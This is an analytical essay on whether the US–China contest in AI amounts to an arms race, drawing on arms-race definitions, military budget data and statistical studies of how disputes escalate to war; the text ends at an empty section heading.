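# What research on arms races and war says about US–China competition in AI

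## The arms race question and the AI contest

An arms race is a contest in which two rival states build up military power abnormally fast, each in response to the other. The standard examples are the battleship race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In *Arms Races and the Decision to go to War* (Strachan, Deveraux and colleagues, 2026), an interview at the US Army War College, the British military historian Hew Strachan dates arms races from about 1850. Before then, he argues, weapons changed too slowly for the term to be very useful.

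American officials and executives have talked of a race with China over artificial intelligence since 2017, when the Chinese government set a goal of becoming a world leader in the field by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea from then on through newspaper advertisements, lobbying campaigns and congressional hearings. Some security specialists dislike the term "arms race". Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) opens by stating that there is no AI arms race, and James Lewis, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, attributes the metaphor to intellectual laziness. The dispute over the label rests on an older disagreement about whether arms races lead to war.

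### Do arms races cause wars?

Scholars have given three broad answers to whether arms races cause war: that races provoke wars, that races are symptoms of hostility with other causes, and that wars happen when a state fails to arm.

The argument that arms races provoke war starts from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. The second state arms in reply, the first takes this as proof of bad intentions, and the cycle continues until a crisis they might otherwise have settled ends in fighting. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave a classic account of the dilemma in 1978. Scharre sets out a gap in this reasoning found by Charles Glaser, another political scientist. Making a rival less safe is not necessarily bad, since it may deter the rival from attacking. The harm comes from how the rival responds, so even on this account a race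 is dangerous only under certain conditions. If the response only restores the old balance, both states have wasted money, but if it brings in weapons that favour the attacker, both are in more danger than when they started.

Strachan argues that arms races are symptoms, because states build weapons for the same deep political reasons that they go to war. He points to races that ended without war. In the mid-nineteenth century France built the armoured warship *La Gloire*, Britain answered with the *Warrior*, and the two navies kept measuring themselves against each other for about half a century. The rivalry ended in the Entente, a diplomatic understanding, because the two governments needed to settle who would control the Mediterranean and North Africa, and fear of each other's ships had little to do with it. The Cold War, a far larger competition in nuclear and conventional arms, also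 ended without a war between the superpowers.

Others see the danger in arming too little. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, claims that every war that followed a build-up resulted from the weakness of the side under attack. It applies this to Taiwan, arguing that American caution about arming would tempt Beijing to try a quick seizure. The claim about every war is too sweeping to be much use as evidence. Attackers generally choose victims they expect to beat, so most wars will have a weak victim, whether or not a build-up came first. The milder claim that arming can deter attack is easier to defend, and Strachan accepts it too.

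The argument has lasted so long partly because successful deterrence is hard to observe. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) suggested that earlier statistical studies may have suffered from a selection effect that kept them from distinguishing races that escalate from races that deter. Researchers who start with a list of confrontations and ask which became wars miss every confrontation that a build-up prevented.

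The entries on such a list are militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, whether or not war follows. A widely used list, the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, covers 1816 to 2014 and so ends before the present contest over AI began. An episode counts only if the force, or the threat of it, is explicitly aimed at another state's government, forces, property or territory, so a ban on chip sales would not qualify even if its intent were hostile.

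Researchers usually group these disputes by pairs of states, called dyads. Some dyads are also rivalries, which are lasting hostile relations with repeated disputes or a mutual expectation of conflict. A second essay in War on the Rocks says that competitors fight over a particular policy outcome, while rivals fight over whether the other side can keep competing at all. It counts China as a rival of the United States. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), arms races are most dangerous within an existing rivalry, where they are associated with a markedly higher probability of war, and the AI contest is taking place within one. The same paper warns against reading too much into that correlation, because arms races do not reliably cause war and much depends on whether two states are responding to each other or just modernising at the same time.

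### The contest in late 2026

AI, unlike a battleship, is a general-purpose technology that spreads into most sectors and improves over decades, as electricity did. Such technologies can change the balance of power without an arms race. The industrial revolution, Scharre's example, changed it on a scale that few military build-ups have matched. In 1790 China had roughly a third of the world's manufacturing output and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent and China 6 percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land.

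AI is also dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. For example, a model that finds faults in a company's software can also find them in an enemy's. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Training and running them takes processing power, known as compute, which comes mostly from advanced chips in data centres.

Private companies build the frontier models in both countries. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a changing group of dozens in China. The Chinese field includes DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and Alibaba. Chinese developers accounted for seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models in March 2026, according to Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026). The two fields are partly connected. USCC's *China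 Bulletin* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, notes accusations that several Chinese labs relied on large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another.

Investors pay for most of this, and American firms find them more easily. Political Wire's *China's AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic raised more than $80 billion when it went public, while Chinese technology companies are struggling to find the money to keep up. The Chinese state tries to fill part of the gap with public funds, government purchasing and what it calls patient capital, which can wait years for a return. The US government acts more as a customer and promoter.

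In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the Trump administration says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI and aims to win it. In the preamble, the president calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Most of the plan, however, is about business. The administration wants lighter regulation, more electricity and data centres, and exports of American AI to allies, with the private sector leading. It also wants tighter enforcement of chip export controls and faster adoption of AI in the Department of Defense.

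It is less clear what winning would mean, and views among American officials have changed. Several of President Biden's advisers feared that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people at most cognitive tasks, would gain lasting dominance. Under Trump, the adviser David Sacks said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", as Transformer reports. Someone who holds the first view has reason to fear a rival's breakthrough as they would a new weapon, while someone who holds the second would see the contest as one for market share.

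China's stated aims for AI are mostly about adoption. The State Council, China's executive branch, set them out in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (August 2025), which covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The State Council wants smart devices and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to pass 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 it wants China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society". The policy gives more space to farm machinery and elder care than to national security, which it mentions in a clause about governance.

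AGI is absent from AI+ but appears in the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national blueprint for 2026 to 2030, which China's legislature approved in March 2026. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) says this is the first time a major national policy document has mentioned AGI. The wording is cautious. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) quotes the draft as saying that China will "explore development paths" of AGI. Outside readers have interpreted the plan differently. Caixin's commentator found its tone on AI remarkably subdued, whereas MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlighted a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. Both readings can be right if Beijing badly wants technological leadership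 but expects most of AI's benefits to come from spreading it through the economy, which is how the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* interprets the plan.

A published plan is weak evidence about unpublished ones, and a government's conduct is a better guide. Transformer points out that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise the country's compute, as a serious state drive for AGI would require. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), though they think an American sprint could provoke it into racing.

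Both the Chinese and American militaries want AI. China's Five-Year Plan prioritises its military's move towards "intelligentised" warfare, which Janes, a defence publisher, associates with AI, unmanned and autonomous systems, and networked information. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered AI into a variety of military systems on the grounds that "speed wins", according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Speed already matters in a few narrow tasks, such as defending ships and bases against incoming missiles, which is automated because people react too slowly. Scharre worries that each side will hand over more of the battlefield to machines just to keep pace with the other, and he expects the quickest adoption in cyberwarfare. But he told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the American defence budget, and that the two countries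 are in an "adoption competition" over whose military can put the technology to use.

### When an old finding applies to a new case

A finding's external validity, meaning whether it holds outside the cases and period it came from, depends on the kind of finding.

Suppose that, among pairs of states with militarized disputes since 1816, those in an arms race went to war more often. That finding applies to a new pair if the pair belongs to the population studied and researchers can measure its arms race in the same way. The United States and China are two states in a rivalry, so they meet the first condition fairly easily. The measurement condition is harder to meet, because the older studies measured military build-ups and most of the money in AI is private.

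A causal finding applies to a new case if the conditions its mechanism needs are present, even if the case looks different. The security dilemma, for example, needs two states that fear each other and a step by one that the other cannot safely dismiss as harmless. That step could be building a fleet or, in principle, a data centre. A superficial resemblance is weak evidence that a finding applies, and calling a competition a race does not by itself create the conditions for war.

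*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, provides some support for this approach. Hatz found that many uses of the analogy did not rely on the two technologies being alike. Researchers can also learn from finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why. Her review is about governance and does not test any theory of war, so it supports the method but not any particular result.

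The Anglo-German naval race shows that a rivalry can meet one part of the test without meeting the other. It began around 1905 and was easy to follow for four reasons. Battleships were large and anyone could count them. Governments ordered them. The balance was roughly known, and Britain had a formula for it, the two-power standard, under which its navy should be able to fight the next two largest at once. After Britain settled its differences with France, each side knew who its rival was.

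AI lacks the first three of these features. Scharre, Lewis, and Rendall and colleagues all agree that AI systems cannot be counted as ships or missiles can. Governments do not place the main orders; Lewis describes dozens of private actors following market forces. The balance of capabilities is also unknown. Rendall and colleagues call existing assessments imprecise and frequently off target, and Lewis remarks that there are so many competing statistics that a careful selection will support any story. AI does have the fourth feature, a visible rival, though this is clearer in US government documents than in Chinese ones.

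Those gaps are a serious problem for applying the statistical findings to AI, which has no comparable measure for a rate of escalation calculated from fleets and budgets. They tell us much less about whether the contest could cause a war, because the Anglo-German race had all four features and, in Strachan's account, still did not cause the First World War. Early in 1914 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, thought relations with Germany were calmer than they had been for years. The July crisis began in the Balkans, Germany was planning for a war on land, and Britain came in over Belgium. If countable ships and a known balance did not bring on that war, their absence from AI is no reason to expect peace. It could even make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues suggest that two states unable to judge the balance might each go to war believing that it had a good chance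 of winning.

Strachan adds that people disproportionately remember the arms races they could measure with a single number. In the same years, every European army was racing to acquire quick-firing field artillery, but hardly anyone discusses that race. The guns were mass-produced and were only one of many weapons used on land, so no single number could represent the contest.

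## Whether military and AI spending meets the definition of an arms race

Paul Scharre's claim in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that there is no AI arms race depends on a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace published in 1979. Under that definition, an arms race involves "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays" of two or more nations, driven by the pressure of their competition rather than by unrelated domestic forces. Wallace applied the term only to states with roughly comparable capabilities whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.

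Each part of the definition excludes cases that people might otherwise call arms races. If one state arms while its rival does not, the growth is not simultaneous. If a government orders warships to keep its shipyards open, the cause is domestic. Two distant states that happen to rearm in the same decade are not interdependent, and a great power and its small neighbour are not comparable.

Wallace distinguished "abnormal" growth in military budgets from the historical norm of 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In arms races, budgets grew by more than 10 percent a year, and sometimes by 20 to 25 percent. On this definition, a state that modernises its forces at the normal pace is not in an arms race, even if it has a particular enemy in mind. China's military budget growth falls between the two ranges, at 5 to 10 percent a year.

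Later researchers needed rules they could apply to many pairs of states over almost two centuries. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison's rule, as other scholars usually report it, requires both states to increase either military spending or troop numbers by at least 8 percent a year for three consecutive years. Michael Horn's rule, which Susan Sample took up in the 1990s, compares each state with its own past. Roughly, each state's military spending must have grown faster over the previous decade than its long-run average, and faster in the second half of that decade than in the first. A state that habitually makes steep increases could therefore meet the 8 percent rule but not Horn's.

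### The two military budgets

SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets, estimates that China's military spending rose by 7.4 percent after inflation in 2025, to $336 billion, while American spending fell by 7.5 percent, to $954 billion. Neither country's spending grew abnormally over a longer period. Between 2016 and 2025 it rose by 62 percent in China, or about 5.5 percent a year, and by 11 percent in the United States, or about 1.2 percent a year.

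The 2025 increase was China's largest in a decade, so on SIPRI's figures China's military spending has not grown by 8 percent in any recent year, let alone three in a row. China also fails Horn's rule, because its spending has grown more slowly over the past decade than its longer-run average. *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, shows spending rising from $86 billion in 2006 to $335 billion in 2025 in constant dollars, an average of about 7.4 percent a year. Spending grew faster before American officials began to talk of an AI race than it has since.

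The fall in US military spending in 2025 had little to do with China. SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor, and Congress provided no new supplementary money for Ukraine that year. The United States kept funding weapons it would want in a conflict with China, including $13.9 billion for Virginia-class submarines. Without the change in aid, US spending would have been closer to flat, but nothing in SIPRI's account suggests growth near 10 percent.

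Official and estimated figures for Chinese military spending differ much more in level than in growth. China's official budget grew by 7.2 percent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025 and by 7 percent in 2026, before adjusting for inflation. The 2025 budget was about $247 billion, well below SIPRI's estimate, because the official total omits some military research, parts of the space programme and the running costs of provincial bases. These omissions affect the growth rate only if the fraction left out changes, and the American estimates that CSIS collects suggest that it has shrunk. In 2002 the US Department of Defense thought that China's actual spending might be four times the official figure or more. By 2025 it estimated that spending was 32 to 63 percent above the official figure. If both estimates were right, the official figures overstate the long-run growth in China's spending, because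 part of the increase was existing spending that the government had begun to include in the published budget.

Consumer prices in China barely rose between 2023 and 2025, so nominal growth of 7 percent in the military budget was close to 7 percent in real terms. If inflation had been 2 or 3 percent, real growth in the same budgets would have been in or near Wallace's normal range.

Higher estimates of Chinese military spending make the two states look more comparable. SIPRI estimates that the United States spent 2.8 times as much as China in 2025, down from 3.2 times in 2024. A study by Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, which CSIS cites, adjusted for lower prices in China and estimated Chinese spending at about $471 billion in 2024. By that estimate, the United States spent a little over twice as much as China that year. Scharre wrote that the two countries arguably met Wallace's conditions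 on comparability and interdependence, and they are closer now than they were then.

The Trump administration's defense budget request for fiscal year 2027 made the argument for calling this an arms race much stronger. CSIS puts the request at $1.54 trillion, 41 percent above the nearly $1.09 trillion for 2026. That increase would exceed Wallace's threshold at any plausible rate of inflation.

Congress has not enacted the Pentagon's proposed $1.5 trillion budget. On 1 September, lawmakers voted for a continuing resolution, a stopgap that holds spending at the previous year's level, which lasts until 11 December (Hadley 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). The Pentagon therefore began the fiscal year with its 2026 base budget of $838.5 billion, a small cut after inflation. Another stopgap is the most likely next step. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits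 on the committee that writes the spending bills, expects one that lasts until February or March (Trapnell 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

The administration had hoped to get $350 billion of its request through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass a budget bill without opposition votes, but Republicans could not agree among themselves. Rainey (2026) reported in *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* that by late October defence officials were working on a plan closer to $1.1 trillion. After the midterm elections, McDougall (2026) judged in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* that a reconciliation bill was likely off the table, and noted that the presumed next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was talking about a $1 trillion cap. The top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee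 also expects a total closer to $1 trillion, according to Beinart (2026) in *Coons*.

House Appropriations Committee Democrats put the House version of the annual military spending bill now before Congress at $1.072 trillion, an increase of $234 billion, or 28 percent. Some of that increase comes from how the money is counted, because the 2026 base budget left out one-time money from a 2025 reconciliation act that the armed forces were also spending. According to *Defense, 2027*, a summary by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, the Senate version moves into the annual budget nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time money. When all the money in each year is included, a 2027 total near $1.1 trillion would be about level with 2026. This comparison is rough because the bills and the totals cover slightly different accounts.

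| Measure | China | United States | Above 10 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI, 2025, after inflation | +7.4% | −7.5% | Neither |
| SIPRI, yearly average 2016–25, after inflation | +5.5% | +1.2% | Neither |
| Latest official budget (China, 2026) and current stopgap (US, 2027), before inflation | +7% | 0% | Neither |
| The same, with the House bill in place of the stopgap | +7% | +28% | US only |
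| The same, with the full request | +7% | +41% | US only |

The United States and China do not both meet the threshold on any of these measures. China usually announces its budget in March, so its response to the American request is not yet known, but its announced increases have stayed in single digits since 2016. A researcher classifying the two countries today would probably record them as rivals that are not in an arms race.

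A single very large American budget would not by itself meet Wallace's definition, which concerns outlays, the money actually spent. The US government often takes years to spend what Congress provides. Of the $127 billion that Congress gave the Pentagon for Ukraine between 2022 and 2025, the Pentagon had paid out only $65.1 billion by the end of 2025. If it spent a one-off $350 billion evenly over five years, that would add $70 billion to each year's outlays, which would grow by about 6 percent in the first year and not at all in the next four. Under the 8 percent rule, both the United States and China would need three consecutive years of growth at that rate.

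It would also be unclear whether rivalry with China had caused the increase. Rainey says part of the request is for replenishing weapons stocks that the war with Iran ran down, and for a missile shield, Golden Dome, and a new class of battleships. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China first among adversaries, followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea. Wallace's wording does not strictly exclude a war with Iran, since it is not a domestic force, but such a war is not competition with China. Some purchases serve both purposes. For example, the Senate bill pays for more long-range anti-ship missiles and for security partnerships with Taiwan and the Philippines.

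The rivalry is clearer in what China buys than in how much it spends. CSIS dates the serious start of China's military modernisation to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, which exposed how little its forces could do to deter foreign intervention. China's military spending was 1.7 percent of GDP in 2025, the same as its average for 2016 to 2024, which suggests that the budget mostly follows the economy. A government trying to outspend a rival would normally spend a growing share of national income on its military. The American share also did not grow, falling from 3.4 percent in 2016 to 3.1 percent in 2025.

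### Military AI on its own

Nobody publishes a reliable total for military AI spending, so Scharre used a cruder test. He took a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of a budget of over $700 billion, and concluded that this was far too little to be called an arms race.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* describes a 2027 request of $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests drones and the software that coordinates them. That is about 240 times the $225.9 million the group received in 2026, 11 times Scharre's figure for all AI research, and 3.6 percent of the requested budget. If Congress had agreed to the request, Scharre's objection about scale would have been much weaker.

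All but $1 billion of the money depended on the reconciliation bill. In mid-October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion from it for autonomous and robotic systems, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that a new military command for autonomous warfare was relying on the same bill for its start-up money. The annual bills provide far less. The House committee's bill gives the group $1 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, while the Senate committee's bill has an additional $3 billion.

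Those sums are between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of the budget, less than the share Scharre dismissed in 2021, but they would still be at least four times what the group received in 2026. A growth threshold is not very useful for a programme that starts near zero, because even a small increase will exceed it. Wallace applied his 10 percent threshold to whole military budgets, where growth that large forces a government to borrow, raise taxes or cut other spending.

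Drone spending is also a poor proxy for AI spending. Much of it would buy aircraft, engines and batteries, and it leaves out AI for intelligence analysis, logistics and cyberwarfare. The Pentagon could buy ten times as many drones without improving their AI, and it could introduce AI in most of its offices without the cost appearing under a budget heading that mentions AI.

No comparable figure exists for China. Most of China's defence white papers divide military spending into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. Equipment reached 42.4 percent of the total in 2024, the highest on record, but China does not say how much of it involved AI. The official total also omits some military research and development, where much of the AI spending is likely to be. Simultaneous growth is the core of Wallace's definition. American spending on military AI has grown quickly from a small base,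 but outsiders cannot tell whether China's has grown at the same time.

### Counting the data centres

If private investment in AI were included, growth in American spending could pass Wallace's threshold even with a flat military budget. Suppose that American military spending stays at $954 billion for a year while firms raise their investment in data centres from $400 billion to $600 billion. These round numbers are roughly what the largest American cloud companies reported for 2025 and planned for 2026. The combined total would rise by 15 percent, well past the threshold.

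China would need less private investment to reach abnormal growth, since its military budget is already growing by about 7 percent a year. If that continued while Chinese investment in AI rose from, say, $40 billion to $60 billion, the combined total would grow by about 12 percent. Both countries would then have abnormal growth at the same time.

A total that includes private investment no longer fits Wallace's definition, which covers military spending. The firms are building data centres mainly to sell services to customers. The same method would have found an arms race in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s if the boom had taken place in two rival countries. Scharre argues that adding private investment gives a larger figure but weakens the case for the word "arms", because most of the money does not go into weapons.

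A more careful version would count only the computing capacity that an army could use. A data centre that trains commercial models can also run military ones, and a government might requisition some of it in an emergency. The result then depends almost entirely on the fraction of private investment counted. In the American example above, counting 5 percent makes the total grow by 1 percent. Counting half makes it grow by just under 9 percent, which is still below Wallace's threshold but would meet the 8 percent rule if it lasted three years and China kept pace. Nobody knows the right fraction, and it probably differs between the two countries because their governments have different powers over private firms.

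### Other names for the contest

In the master's thesis *The Military AI Competition Between the United States and China*, Karaca (2026) takes four conditions for an arms race from the literature: a disagreement between two states over the balance of power, a working military relationship between them, new technology suited to weapons, and a sudden and lasting rise in both their defence budgets. Karaca finds that the United States and China meet the first three conditions but not the fourth, and concludes that their competition is not an arms race.

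Someone could still call the competition an arms race by rejecting the spending condition. Scharre accepts that scholars use different thresholds and that some definitions have no clear threshold. The strategist Colin Gray's 1971 definition, for instance, covers adversaries that are rapidly improving their weapons or buying more of them, as long as each side shapes its forces with the other in mind. The United States and China fit this definition fairly well, but so do most pairs of hostile states with modern armies, which makes it less useful for identifying the dangerous pairs.

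Outside academic work, people have used the phrase "arms race" mostly to urge action. In 2020 Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief buyer, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". A 2015 open letter from AI and robotics researchers used the phrase to urge restraint, warning that a global arms race would be virtually inevitable if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons. Neither argument depended on a measured rate of growth.

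Scharre accepts that the term "arms race" fits in one sense. Biologists use it when predators and prey keep adapting to each other, for example when one evolves stronger claws and the other thicker armour. The contest over battlefield speed that worries Scharre could be a race of this kind, even if neither side's budget grew unusually fast. He prefers other terms for the contest as a whole. He thinks countries may well be in a "technology race" to adopt AI across their economies, and he calls the military part a "security competition".

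His preference is partly practical. He asks governments to avoid talk of an AI arms race because it may encourage other states to cut corners on testing. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. To meet a funding deadline, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The case is good evidence that skipping tests can be deadly, but because no rival was involved, it does not show that talk of an arms race leads anyone to skip them.

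## What the statistical record of past races can say about this one

Some of the statistical findings on arms races do not apply to the United States and China, because the two countries do not meet the usual spending thresholds for an arms race. But researchers also had to measure rivalry and territorial disputes to separate their effects from those of weapons, and the findings on rivalry and territory do not depend on how anyone classifies AI.

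### What researchers count

The Correlates of War Project supplies most of the data, which begin in 1816. It grades each militarized dispute by the most serious step that either side took, from a threat up to a war, defined as at least 1,000 battle deaths. Putting a fleet on alert or seizing another country's fishing boat can count as a dispute, and most disputes never come close to war. Researchers identify arms races using the project's yearly figures for military spending and troop numbers.

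In most studies, researchers start with disputes that have already begun and examine which ones became wars. Most pairs of states don't fight in most years, so a list of disputes gives researchers a few hundred cases in which war was at least conceivable. But such a list cannot show whether arms races prevent or provoke disputes, a selection effect that Gibler and colleagues identified.

### Three counts of major-power disputes

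Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, asked whether serious disputes between major powers were more likely to become all-out wars after an arms race. He fitted a smooth curve to each state's arms spending, estimated how fast spending was growing just before the dispute, multiplied the two states' growth rates, and counted a high product as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed a race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71. Wallace thought this had implications for the debate over SALT II, a treaty to limit nuclear arms that the superpowers were then negotiating.

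Critics soon pointed out that multiplying the growth rates lets one state produce a "race" almost by itself. If one budget grows by 30 percent and the other by 3 percent, the product is 90, about the same as if both had grown by 9.5 percent. Wallace had also not published enough detail for others to reproduce his index. In a reply, *Arms Races and Escalation*, Diehl (1983) tried to replicate the finding with major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970 and a different measure of arms races, and the difference nearly disappeared. Three of 13 disputes with a race became wars, against 9 of 73 without one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With so few races, one more war would have raised the rate from 23 to 31 percent.

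Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the matter by testing different measures of arms races on different sets of disputes. In every combination, disputes that followed a race were significantly more likely to become wars. The table includes the test of Diehl's measure on all disputes between major powers.

| Study | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
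|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

A gap as wide as the one Sample found would appear by chance about three times in 10,000 if arms races made no difference. She also found that many of the disputes Wallace and Diehl had recorded as races without wars were between states that went to war with each other within five years. In her later work, the link between arms races and war remained after she controlled for the issue at stake, earlier disputes, the burden of military spending and the balance of power.

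Sample's result is much weaker than Wallace's, and it gives little support to the view that an arms race makes war nearly certain or that two states without one are safe. Almost three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race ended without war, and 17 of the 31 wars broke out without an arms race.

None of these counts could be used to test whether arms races deter disputes, so Gibler and colleagues identified races among strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993 without reference to when disputes occurred. They found that races made both disputes and wars more likely, with no sign of deterrence. Because hostility between two states might explain both the arming and the fighting, they also used a model that treats the start of a dispute and the outbreak of war as separate steps, and they got the same result.

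In *Just Part of the Game?* (2011), Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl found that arms races are most dangerous inside an existing rivalry. In their review of this literature, Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou describe the role of races within rivalries as secondary but still important. The importance of rivalry is not settled, because Sample found that before 1946 build-ups were associated with escalation whether or not the two states were rivals.

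### Where a race could raise the risk of war

The yearly risk of war between two states is roughly the number of disputes they have in a year multiplied by the chance that each becomes a war. Suppose two states have a dispute every other year. If 8 percent of disputes become wars, which is Sample's rate for disputes without a race, their risk of war is about 4 percent a year. If 26 percent do, which is her rate for disputes after a race, the risk is about 13 percent. If the race also doubled the number of disputes, as Gibler and colleagues' findings suggest it might in some cases, the yearly risk would reach about 26 percent.

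These numbers are far too high for two nuclear powers, but the same arithmetic applies at any level of risk. An arms race that changes neither the number of disputes nor their chance of escalating doesn't change the risk of war, however expensive the race becomes. When a Chinese company matches an American model six months after its release, that doesn't send more coastguard ships to a disputed reef or make the captain of a ship already there more likely to open fire. Anyone who argues that competition in AI makes war more likely therefore has to explain how it leads to more disputes or makes them more likely to escalate. It might lead to more disputes if cheap unmanned vessels led both navies to patrol more often, or make escalation more likely if commanders had less time to think.

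*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* divides the chain into more steps, for wars that start between smaller states. It multiplies the rate of such wars by the chance that great powers back opposite sides, the chance that this creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that de-escalation fails. The paper concludes that AI will probably make great powers more likely to get involved, partly because unmanned weapons make involvement cheaper and easier to deny. But deniability can also help a government back down, so the same change could make involvement more likely and failed de-escalation less likely. The paper expresses more confidence that the overall risk will rise than about how much.

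### Problems with applying the findings to the AI contest

The major-power studies rest on very few pairs of states. The eight major powers of 1914 formed only 28 pairs, and a few pairs account for many of the disputes in these studies. France and Germany, for example, confronted each other over Morocco in 1905 and again in 1911, with much the same grievances. The standard statistical test treats two such crises as unrelated. Sample's 257 disputes therefore provide less evidence than 257 unrelated disputes would, and her result is less certain than odds of three in 10,000 imply.

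The two world wars can inflate the apparent link between arms races and war. When researchers divide the First World War into pairs of states, Germany's wars with Russia, France and Britain count as three cases, although they grew out of one crisis and began within days of each other. Most of Europe was arming at the time, so each pair looks like another race that ended in war. Wallace even included the Soviet attack on Japan in August 1945, although both countries had spent years building up their forces to fight other enemies. Sample found that the link remained after removing the disputed world-war pairs, which is good evidence that a few odd coding decisions did not create it. Even so, arms races may have been unusually dangerous in the first half of the twentieth century. Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of the mathematical study of war, found that historians mentioned an arms race in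 connection with only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, though he suspected that they had missed some.

The difficulty of measuring arms races is a more direct problem for AI. Because budgets do not reveal motives, many researchers now speak of "mutual military build-ups" and reserve "arms race" for cases where they know two states were arming against each other. Real races can also fail to show up in budget data. Nioutsikos and colleagues note that some researchers have found no mutual build-up ever between Greece and the Ottoman Empire or its successor, Turkey, although the Greeks and Ottomans fought four wars. Yet after losing to the Greek navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottomans set out to acquire two dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the day. Greece ordered its own, but they would arrive later, so its leaders seriously considered attacking first. Budget data are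 unlikely to be a good guide to a race in software if they can fail to show one in battleships.

The statistical estimates describe how much the chance of war changes, on average, when military budgets or troop numbers grow fast. There is no way to convert a billion dollars spent on data centres into percentage points of that growth. Even if such spending frightened the other government, the estimates could not show how much.

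States also do not enter arms races at random. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* tries to explain why governments race when, given the expense, they should prefer to settle their disagreements first. It treats racing as a way for states that are uncertain about each other to reveal information, and finds races most likely when states are competing over something they value highly. The same stakes might lead to war even without a race. Comparing pairs of states that raced with pairs that did not will then attribute to the race danger that was already there. Comparing rivals only with other rivals reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the same rivals care more about their quarrel in some years than in others.

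Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still needed to find out whether the link between races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. A race might make leaders readier to fight, or it might strengthen hardliners, who then block a compromise. The link would be spurious if the race and the war had the same political causes, as Strachan argues. In that case, a pause in AI development would not make a war over Taiwan less likely, though it might be worthwhile for other reasons. Crescenzi and Diehl wanted more research that follows the same states over time and relies less on spending data. Both changes would help in studying AI competition, though it is so recent that there are few years of it to study.

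Trade is largely missing from these studies. Richardson thought that threats minus cooperation mattered, and he used trade to measure cooperation. The United States and China trade hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of goods a year, while American trade with the Soviet Union was always small. This may not make the US–China contest safer than the Cold War was, since trade between the rival alliances was also growing before 1914. Richardson doubted that trade could do much to stop a race. He estimated that in the 1930s it would have had to grow two and a half times as fast as it had fallen in the Depression.

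### The change after 1945

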